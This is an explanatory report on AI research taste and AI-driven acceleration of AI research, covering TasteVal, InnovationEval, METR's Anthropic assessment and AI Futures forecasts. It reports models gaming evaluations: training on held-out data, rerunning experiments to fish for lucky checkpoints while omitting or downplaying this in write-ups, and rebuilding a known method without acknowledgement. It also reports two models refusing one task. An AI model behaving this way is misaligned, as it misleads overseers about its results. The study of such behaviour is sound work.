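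### Habits and thinking time

Unlike the strongest experts, Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see how much the result varied by chance, so it was more likely to mistake a chance improvement for a real one. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway through. On average, people proposed about 49 experiments per run and cancelled five, while Fable 5.1 proposed about 24 and cancelled fewer than one.

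Models have improved in other habits. Older models such as o1 often found one workable solution and then mostly adjusted its settings. Newer models more often keep finding improvements late in a run. Fable 5.1 improved its solution after the thirtieth hour of computing in 43 percent of its runs, compared with 21 percent for GPT-5.

Letting a model think for longer also helps. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier was 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at the highest. In a further test on six of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn did not let it sit idle until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. This made it about 1.4 times as efficient as the highest ordinary setting and cost 53 percent more, although the margin of error included no improvement. The model read more widely, predicted results and wrote down what would make it stop an experiment.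 A company short of chips for experiments might therefore make better use of them by having its models think for longer, though the thinking also needs chips.

### Is the comparison fair to the models?

Splitting the work between a Researcher and a Coder could make models look worse than they are, because the Researcher never sees the code. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore let Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its compute multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the Coder, a difference well within the margin of error. When it did both jobs, it completed about three times as many training runs and cost about half as much.

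Models might also have scored well by cheating. After each run, an AI auditor looked for submissions that broke the rules. The most common violation was training on data reserved for checking progress. Jaffe and Sherburn confirmed the flagged cases by hand and excluded them. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0 at its highest setting.

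Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated this as missing data. Leaving out that task for everyone barely changes Opus 5.5's multiplier, which becomes 2.25.

The setup may have been less convenient for people. The monitors rejected about six proposals per run from experts and about one every two runs from Opus 5.5. Most of the experts' rejected proposals left out necessary details. Experts had far fewer rejections by the last ten hours, so they seem to have learned what the Coder needed. But rejected proposals used no computing time, so they should have had little direct effect on the compute multiplier.

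### Has AI passed the best human researcher?

The TasteVal baseline is the best of about three people on each task. That is a much lower bar than the best researcher in the world but a higher one than a typical expert, especially since each model's result is an average.

The AI Futures Model places the best researcher in a thousand 3.1 standard deviations above the median, with 3.7 times the median taste. The best of three people chosen at random is, on average, about 0.85 standard deviations above the median. If TasteVal's experts were typical of a leading laboratory, a rough estimate is that the best researcher in a thousand would have 2.6 times the taste of the best-of-three baseline, slightly more than Opus 5.5's 2.3 times.

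This estimate depends on a small survey and treats every difference between experts as skill, though some of it was probably luck. If the recruits were better than typical laboratory researchers, the best researcher in a thousand would have a smaller lead over them, and Opus 5.5 might already be better than that researcher. In any case, the 95 percent interval for Opus 5.5 runs from barely above the baseline to well above 2.6, so TasteVal cannot show whether AI has passed the best human even in experimental taste.

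The small scale of the tasks is another reason for doubt. An experiment on one chip uses little enough compute to repeat, while researchers at a frontier laboratory may have only one chance to test an idea at full scale. These researchers also run many experiments in parallel, and TasteVal does not test whether a model can plan a hundred experiments at once as well as it plans them one after another. Jaffe and Sherburn rated their tasks as messier than those in many existing benchmarks, but the tasks leave out some of the most important complications of frontier research.

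### What the trend does to a forecast

One input to the AI Futures Model is how quickly research taste improves as AI becomes more capable in general. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compared each model's compute multiplier with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The multiplier doubled with every 15.7 ECI points before GPT-5.2 and has doubled with every 4.6 points since then.

They put the recent rate into the AI Futures Model, kept Daniel Kokotajlo's other settings from August 2026, and ran 10,000 simulations.

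| | Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings | With TasteVal's recent rate |
|---|---|---|
| ECI points for each doubling of taste | about 8 | 4.6 |
| Runs with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Going from 8 ECI points to 4.6 means the same gain in general ability improves taste about 1.7 times as much, which is enough to push many simulations over the threshold for a taste-only singularity.

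The measured rate is uncertain, however, and its 95 percent interval of 3.1 to 8.8 ECI points includes Kokotajlo's original value of about 8. The calculation also assumes that a trend seen for less than a year will last until superintelligence. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that the trend may slow if further gains require new ideas instead of better tuning and adaptation. It could also speed up if companies start training models specifically for experimental taste.

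The calculation also assumes that taste improves at the same rate on frontier research as on one-chip tasks. Models could be worse at large experiments without affecting the result, as long as they were improving equally fast at both. If they are improving faster at small experiments, the forecast is too aggressive. A second calculation by Jaffe and Sherburn, based on an economic model of self-improvement, depends on the same assumption.

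The calculation also holds only if the parts of taste that TasteVal does not measure, including problem choice, improve just as quickly. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) argues that AI will learn some kinds of judgement much more slowly because they are hard to score. Researchers can check fairly soon whether an improvement in a small model carries over to a large one, so AI can practise predicting whether it will. It is harder to check whether a model with a better test score is also more useful in the real world.

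In ronbodkin's model, AI's judgement about what will carry over to large models improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, but its judgement about real-world usefulness improves by only half a standard deviation. At those rates, AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks arrives in February 2029. If both kinds of judgement improve by three standard deviations, it arrives in June 2027. The rates are assumptions, but the twenty-month difference shows how much a forecast can depend on judgement about real-world usefulness, which TasteVal does not test.

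Kokotajlo's August settings are out of date. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues brought their forecasts forward and now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, mainly because of METR's estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. They also found that in the median AI Futures Model simulation matching that estimate, AI research taste in September 2026 was only about equal to that of the median human researcher. TasteVal's higher figure for Opus 5.5 is compatible with this if AI is better at small, well-defined experiments than at choosing problems or planning large ones.

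## Can AI systems choose the right problem and find new methods?

The best AI systems now run experiments more efficiently than experts when someone else has chosen the problem and how to score the results. There is much less evidence that they can choose the problem, or invent a method when the known ones are not enough. In tests so far, they have mostly tuned and combined existing methods, and graders have mostly preferred the research questions that people chose. But these tests have serious weaknesses, and some could not have detected AI judgement better than human judgement.

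### Rediscovering a human invention

One way to test whether a model can invent is to ask it for something that people have found but it has never seen. Owen and Bye (2026) did this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* with InnovationEval, an evaluation by Epoch AI. They chose a recent paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a language model learns from feedback on its own failed attempts, such as the error messages from code that didn't run. They asked two models that had never seen the paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, to invent a training method that beats a strong existing one. Each model had no internet access and 3,000 hours of chip time, 75 times as many as a Researcher gets in TasteVal.

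On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but its method made training significantly slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the permitted parts of the method, the figure fell to 15 percent, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

Both models also repeated near-identical training runs, which made them more likely to get a good score by chance. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model being trained. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A company that used such models for research would have to check every result, which would take up some of the time saved.

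It isn't clear how much of the failure was a lack of ideas, because models also struggled to make SDPO work when they had the idea. Before Owen and Bye finished their write-up, newer models came out that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original paper, and Fable 5 didn't either when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text.

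The target was also demanding, because Owen and Bye picked a successful paper and most research projects produce nothing as good. A capable human team with the same budget might have failed too. InnovationEval includes only one paper to rediscover. It shows that these models could not invent a method of this quality on demand, but it does not show how they compare with a typical researcher.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents did much better on an open problem with a clear score. They had to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. A group of Claude agents closed 97 percent, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute. The agents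 designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, so some of what the agents found may have worked only on that test.

### Do winning solutions contain anything new?

Jaffe and Sherburn checked how original the solutions in TasteVal were. They sorted 540 submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, into four classes, and then did the same with the human experts' submissions.

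| Class | What the submission does | Share of human submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows a known recipe and adjusts its settings | 20% |
| Composed | Combines known components in a new way | 72% |
| Modified | Changes the structure of at least one known component | 8% |
| Invented | Contains a component that is new to the literature | 0% |

None of the models' 540 submissions counted as invented either, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs, including failed ones. Submissions did become somewhat more original as models improved. Most submissions from runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5 were tuned, while most from better runs were composed. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, no more than one in 30 of any model's submissions counted as modified.

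The experts invented nothing, so these labels don't show a human advantage. Forty hours on one chip is probably too little time to develop a new component and get it to outperform a good combination of old ones. But the labels mean that a high compute multiplier is not evidence of inventiveness.

An AI model, Fable 5.0, assigned the labels after searching the literature, and AI judgements of novelty can be fragile. The research institute Ai2 reported in *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (2026) that changing a few words in the instructions could shift a model's accuracy at picking the more novel of two ideas by more than 50 percentage points. Letting the models search the literature did not consistently help. These results may apply less to Fable 5.0's labels, because Ai2 tested six older models and asked which idea was more novel, a vaguer question than whether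 a component already exists. Still, labels from human specialists would be stronger evidence.

### Shallow and deep improvements

A laboratory might make a lot of progress by tuning and combining known methods, or it might soon run out of such improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) distinguishes shallow improvements from deep ones. Its main example is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records.

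One deep improvement was Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's internal numbers during training, which came from original research. It cut training time by 21 percent, and several companies have since used it in far larger models. AI systems contributed much smaller improvements. One replaced slow code with a faster library function and saved about 1.2 percent, and another merged two operations on the chip and saved about 0.9 percent. Many of the human records were also shallow or borrowed a known technique, but people also made the deep improvements.

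Cunningham and Shetty, who both work at METR, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, while AI agents find apples faster but only up to a certain height. If λ is the share of apples within the agents' reach, the share left on the tree is

λ·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones. Spending on agents appears only in the first term, so no amount of it will get the high apples picked.

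The numbers in the table are invented. In this example, agents can reach 60 percent of the apples and, for the same money, find those apples five times as fast as people do. One unit of spending is the cost of one person for a week, and a person working alone picks about a tenth of the remaining apples each week.

| Spending, in person-weeks | Apples left by agents alone | Apples left by people alone |
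|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 90% |
| 5 | 45% | 61% |
| 9 | 41% | 41% |
| 18 | 40% | 17% |

In this example, the agents match nine weeks of human work. Doubling their budget achieves almost nothing more, while doubling the human budget removes more than half of the remaining apples. Cunningham and Shetty's loose estimates for real agents in March 2026 range from about a week to a month of professional work. METR (2026) measures a similar crossing point, the budget above which people become more cost-effective than agents. METR expects this budget to be smaller on problems other agents have already worked on.

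If the model is right, each generation of AI that can make harder discoveries brings a burst of progress, after which the pace returns to what people can sustain. The bursts may be hard to see, because companies release new AI models often and each human discovery makes new easy ones possible. Progress could sustain itself without people only if each generation improved the next by more than the previous one had improved it. Measured by METR's time horizon, each doubling in one generation would have to lead to more than one doubling in the next. Whether this happens depends on how many easy discoveries remain.

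Some improvements also have a natural limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of code that uses half of a chip's capacity and so can become at most twice as efficient. If AI improves only some of the algorithms a company depends on, the rest will eventually hold it back, and the acceleration will have been a temporary "growth spurt".

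The apple-picking model explains why a run of small successes might not continue, but it can't predict how high the next generation of agents will reach. It defines a low apple as one an agent can pick, so the only way to measure an apple's height is to have an agent try to pick it. The model also leaves out people who use AI to reach the high apples sooner.

### Choosing the next step

An AI system has to be able to choose a sensible next step before it can choose a whole research programme. Anthropic tested this using sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour. It then showed models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged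 whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The judge favoured Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64 percent of the time.

Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had gone wrong, which makes the models look better. Suppose a researcher and a model each choose a good step half the time, independently of each other, and the judge splits ties evenly. When the researcher has chosen badly, the model wins half the time and ties the other half, so it wins 75 percent of the comparisons. When the researcher has chosen well, the model can only tie or lose, so it wins 25 percent. A model whose judgement only equals the researcher's could therefore score well above 50 percent on moments where the researcher had gone wrong.

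Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models won about 20 percent of the time. Together, the two results are not evidence that the models had better judgement than the researchers, and Anthropic does not present the 64 percent as a like-for-like comparison.

The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative, because both models were tested on the same moments. But the margin of error on each figure is about 8 percentage points, and nobody tried the models' suggestions to see whether they worked. The judge might also have favoured suggestions that resembled its own. The researcher had already chosen the problem, so the test measures experimental taste more than problem choice.

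### Choosing the question

Hall and Myers's *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026) tested more directly how well AI chooses questions, though in political science. They asked 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. As examples of good taste, the models saw summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist and Hall's former adviser. The models produced more than 260 usable proposals. Doctoral students and AI graders compared these with condensed versions of Snyder's papers, without knowing which were which. For each pair, they chose the more convincing design and the more valuable question.

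GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9 percent of the time. GPT-4 and other early models tended to propose crude comparisons, such as comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which may differ in many other ways. From January 2026, almost all new models beat Snyder on design. They looked for natural experiments, in which something close to chance separates otherwise similar cases, as when a candidate barely wins or barely loses an election. But the graders still mostly preferred Snyder's questions.

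The comparison favors the models on design, because Snyder wrote many of these papers decades ago and political scientists have developed better methods since. It favors Snyder on questions, because the sample consisted of highly cited papers from a long career and left out Snyder's less successful ideas. The graders also judged the designs only on paper, and nobody ran the studies.

A bigger problem is that the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that a question's quality may be too unclear a target for AI, or that people may value a question partly because a person asked it. But random disagreement alone would pull the models' win rate towards 50 percent, not make them lose. So the graders probably shared some standard, although it may have been shared mainly among the AI graders.

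### Can anyone measure taste above the human level?

*TASTE*, a benchmark from Anthropic and its fellows programme, uses experts' opinions as its answer key, so a model can score well only by agreeing with them. To build it, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to rate research proposals written by a model. They then tested whether other models could tell which of two proposals a researcher had preferred. On the benchmark's 92 pairs, other researchers' ratings matched these preferences 77 percent of the time. Fable 5 scored 60 percent, and every other model was within the range expected from guessing.

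Reaching even 77 percent took some work. The researchers' first ratings agreed only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent when Baig and colleagues let researchers discuss their ratings in pairs and kept only the confident judgements. The benchmark also leaves out pairs of items with similar ratings, so it covers only cases in which a researcher saw a clear difference.

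Suppose that experts identify the better proposal 80 percent of the time and a model always does. The model would agree with the experts only when they were right, so it would score 80 percent. A model that copied the experts' mistakes would score higher. TASTE can therefore show that a model falls short of experts, but not that it has surpassed them.

*TastyBench*, from December 2025, used citations instead of ratings. It asked models to predict which of 38 papers on training language models had gathered citations fastest, and the models of the time did badly. Citations also reflect human opinion, since they depend on which ideas other researchers noticed and found easy to use. A model that favoured a better idea before the field did would score lower for it. Projects that nobody chose also have no citation count.

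Experimental results don't have this ceiling. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 TasteVal experiments, along with earlier scores from the same runs, and asked them to predict each experiment's score. A researcher who can do this well can skip the experiments that will fail. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the previous score and the smallest error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90 percent of the gap by about October 2030. But a model that predicts scores perfectly on a given problem might still be unable to identify which problem is worth solving.

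A direct test would let people and AI systems each choose projects, give both sets of projects the same resources and compare the results. This would take as long as the projects. It would also need a common measure of value. That is hard to find in political science but easier at an AI company, where a better dataset and a better training method should both lead to better models.

### Is problem choice only a few months behind?

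Anthropic suggests that research taste may be "just another AI capability", which AI systems lack at first and later acquire, as they did the ability to explain why a joke is funny. Study design in Hall and Myers's test fits this pattern. Models did worse than Snyder for years and then overtook Snyder's published designs within a few releases. AI systems have also begun to solve very hard open problems in mathematics, so shallow work by earlier models is a poor guide to what later ones can do.

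But models had passed Snyder on design by January 2026 and still mostly lost on choosing questions in November, so in that field, at least, problem choice was already some ten months behind. The gap may be harder to close because, as ronbodkin argued, AI learns judgement more slowly when it is hard to score. It may take years to find out whether a research direction was worthwhile, and experts who judge it sooner often disagree.

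A permanent gap still seems unlikely. AI companies have records of which of their projects succeeded, and they can train models on those records. Each new model also gives them more evidence about which kinds of research carry over to larger systems. But the tests so far aren't a good basis for predicting when AI will catch up, because none of them measures how well AI chooses problems in AI research against real outcomes.

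How much the delay from waiting for human decisions matters depends on where progress comes from. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, people could keep choosing the directions while AI did nearly everything else, and research would still speed up a great deal. But the company would still have to wait for people to decide, and an AI with taste as good as the best human researcher's is supposed to remove that delay.

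## Is AI already speeding up AI research inside the laboratories?

AI is probably already speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concluded that the company was likely improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. But Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October. METR's estimate is very uncertain, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence for it. It has still persuaded the AI Futures Project that AI will probably be able to take over AI research in 2027.

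### From faster coding to faster progress

A given rise in the pace of AI progress takes a much larger rise in researchers' productivity. Research depends on chips as well as people, and models improve partly because companies train them with more compute, which AI help with research does not increase.

Kwa (2026) worked through part of this calculation for Anthropic, where contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI does not help with anything else. In a Cobb–Douglas function, the increase in a researcher's total output is

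U = M^β

where M is the increase in code (8) and β is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding (0.5). U is then about 2.8, so eight times as much code makes a researcher less than three times as productive.

The estimated gain in overall productivity hardly depends on how easily code can replace other work. If other work were a tight bottleneck, researchers would have moved much of their time away from coding. To produce eight times as much code in the remaining time, they would have needed AI to make each hour of coding at least 23 times as productive. That would have freed so much time for other work that they would still be about 2.75 times as productive overall.

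A more serious problem is that the new code may be less valuable than the old. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI makes Anthropic's code use 1.8 times as many lines for the same work, its researchers are only about twice as productive. Some of the code may also do things nobody would have bothered to code by hand, such as drawing a diagram of every dependency in a project. Kwa's central estimate is that AI coding made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

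To account for compute, Kwa uses a rule suggested by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the speed of research is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. With compute fixed, making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes research 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the speed would take researchers 3.5 times as productive.

Doubling the speed of research would not double the growth of AI ability, because some of that growth comes from training compute. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) adjusts for this. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic. The table makes the same adjustment, assuming that training compute and better software used to contribute equally to progress, and that labour and experiment compute matter equally for improving software.

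| Overall progress, relative to the old pace | Software progress needed | Labour productivity needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

In the second row, training compute grows at its old pace and software improves 2.4 times as fast, so overall progress is (1 + 2.4) ÷ 2 = 1.7 times as fast. Labour productivity has to rise by a factor of 2.4² because experiment compute has not increased with it.

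Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take four to nine times the old productivity, then argues for a higher figure. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so productivity has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. After several months of fast progress, Anthropic may need a tenfold gain. Cotra compares this to giving every researcher ten days of work for each day that passes in the outside world. Hiring ten times as many people would help less, because extra staff bring diminishing returns.

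### How METR reached its estimate

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that they saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models.

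The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. As Brinsa explains, the estimate also depends on assumptions such as how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. Under other reasonable assumptions, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

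When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. The main analysis may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the wider comparison would understate its progress.

Most of the METR team, drawing partly on unpublished evidence, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and models already get nearly everything right on many of Anthropic's benchmarks.

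METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI had caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, although other factors had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more.

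The second researcher was describing faster implementation, not better taste. METR also found that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". In April 2026 Anthropic had likewise said the acceleration was concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. The current speed-up therefore does not test what would happen after AI's research taste passes that of the best human researchers.

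### What Anthropic kept secret

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR writes that the company redacted most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative, to keep other developers from learning details that could help them go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and, according to Cotra, METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI.

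Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), infers from the redactions that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That may be true, but METR warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure about it.

METR took no payment from Anthropic and kept control of its conclusions. But one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and improving its models' abilities. Bot Mutiny reports that this happened before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject. METR noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised the redactions.

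### Did AI cause the acceleration?

Another explanation is that Anthropic was late to adopt a new training method. In 2024 OpenAI began using reinforcement learning on a large scale to train models to reason at length before answering. This method rewards a model for successful attempts. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's scores on the public Epoch index began rising about twice as fast around that time. The growth rate of Anthropic's scores also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Nobody credited AI coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents were not yet good enough. If each company sped up once, and by about the same factor, the same training method may explain both changes.

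This argument is strong for late 2025, and METR also thinks other factors played a large part then. METR and nostalgebraist may disagree more about why Anthropic was still improving its models so quickly a year later. OpenAI's progress also stayed fast after its change in 2024, so sustained speed alone is not evidence that AI contributed. METR's case that the cause has since shifted to AI therefore depends heavily on evidence it could not publish.

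Part of the acceleration may also have been a single jump. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than its Opus models. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone are consistent with one jump at Mythos and no change in the rate of progress. But the scores of unreleased models kept climbing along the steeper line, which rules out a jump alone.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well. In that case, the lasting increase in pace would be smaller than METR's figure of 1.9.

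### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its research rose during 2026. In April, it said the speed-up was well short of a doubling. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, though not yet twice as fast.

The private version of the August report was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, though more than two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

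Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The threshold requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks the company already has.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The company used its own models to rate the work. These estimates show how quickly AI is taking on responsibility, but they cannot be converted directly into a speed-up. People may still be the bottleneck if Claude mostly leads the easier work. Claude may also be leading work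 that nobody had time for before, which could increase the total without making anyone else's work faster.

According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. A new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and investment in its organisation.

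In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing abilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that this means AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than AI improving itself without people.

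The two statements are compatible because, if ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI to keep improving its models at the old pace. AI R&D uplift can therefore be well above 1 even when the trend has not changed. A company can also release models more often by making each improvement smaller. But Google DeepMind's steady index is a reason not to assume that every leading laboratory has sped up as much as Anthropic.

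### What researchers and forecasters said

People at Anthropic have reported much larger gains than the company's pace of progress shows. These figures come from different questions, so they give only a rough idea of the trend.

| Date | Respondents | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Heavy users of AI at Anthropic | Median of 2 times, mean above 3 |
| March 2026 | Anthropic staff | Median of 4 times |
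| October 2026 | Anthropic staff in informal polls | Average of about 12 times |

The November 2025 figures come from a post by Hjalmar Wijk, quoted in *wunan's shortform*. Wijk suspected that staff were overstating their gains. The October figure is less reliable still, because staff voted with emoji reactions in a chat program, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Cotra notes that a twelvefold gain is surprisingly close to the roughly tenfold rise in productivity that Anthropic's new pace would seem to require, but the match is weak evidence because neither number is precise.

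People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them about 20 percent slower. AI has improved greatly since then, and Anthropic's staff have more practice with it, so they are unlikely to misjudge its effect as badly. They could still overestimate their gains by counting work they would never have done without AI.

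METR (2026) tried to separate these effects by asking technical workers in a survey about both their speed and the value of what they produced. It also asked them to estimate the value gained in March 2025 and March 2027. METR considers surveys flawed, because people find it hard to answer complicated numerical questions accurately, but a useful complement to other evidence. Kwa puts the average reported gain at around 2, lower than Anthropic's figures for the same spring.

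Forecasters had expected less acceleration than METR found. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study, developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, of what would happen if AI progress became three times as fast. The designers thought this might transform the economy, so they asked about disasters on the scale of COVID and unprecedented changes in world energy use. By autumn 2026, METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic was improving its models three times as fast as before, though its later study measured progress differently from the pilot.

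Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. In July, Kwa thought the speed of research could double within the next year. Mowshowitz was less surprised by METR's result and thought it matched what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying.

### The November 2026 forecasts

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts on 10 November, five days after METR's report. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. METR's figures imply roughly the same, since 80 percent of a 90 percent increase is a 72 percent increase. By Lifland and colleagues' estimate, the real world was about five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

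The project's model had implied that such a fast pace was very unlikely. Even with Kokotajlo's August settings, the team's most aggressive, it gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. At that time Kokotajlo gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029, and the other authors expected it later. Now all of them think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

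They made several separate calculations of when SAR would arrive.

| Method | Main assumption | Date of SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI progress continues at its recent pace, without speeding up further | July or September 2027 |
| Labour productivity | The gains that staff report keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | AI keeps taking over Anthropic's research work at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
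| Uplift per ECI point | Each extra point on the Epoch index brings a larger proportional gain in uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Toy model by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought | A software intelligence explosion happens | 2027 |
| AI Futures Model | Only simulations that match METR's estimate count | February 2027 (median) |

The extrapolation of research taste is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. If progress continues in a straight line at its recent, faster pace, AI's research taste would match that of the best human researcher in July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the parameters. This forecast does not depend on an intelligence explosion, or on any acceleration beyond what has already happened.

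The full model gives an earlier date for two reasons. In most of the simulations that match METR's estimate, AI already had better taste in September 2026 than the simple extrapolation assumes. The model also lets AI speed up the remaining progress. But when Lifland and colleagues kept only simulations in which AI was also speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May, the forecast moved later. In a typical simulation that reached a 1.7-fold speed-up by November, the speed-up was growing faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

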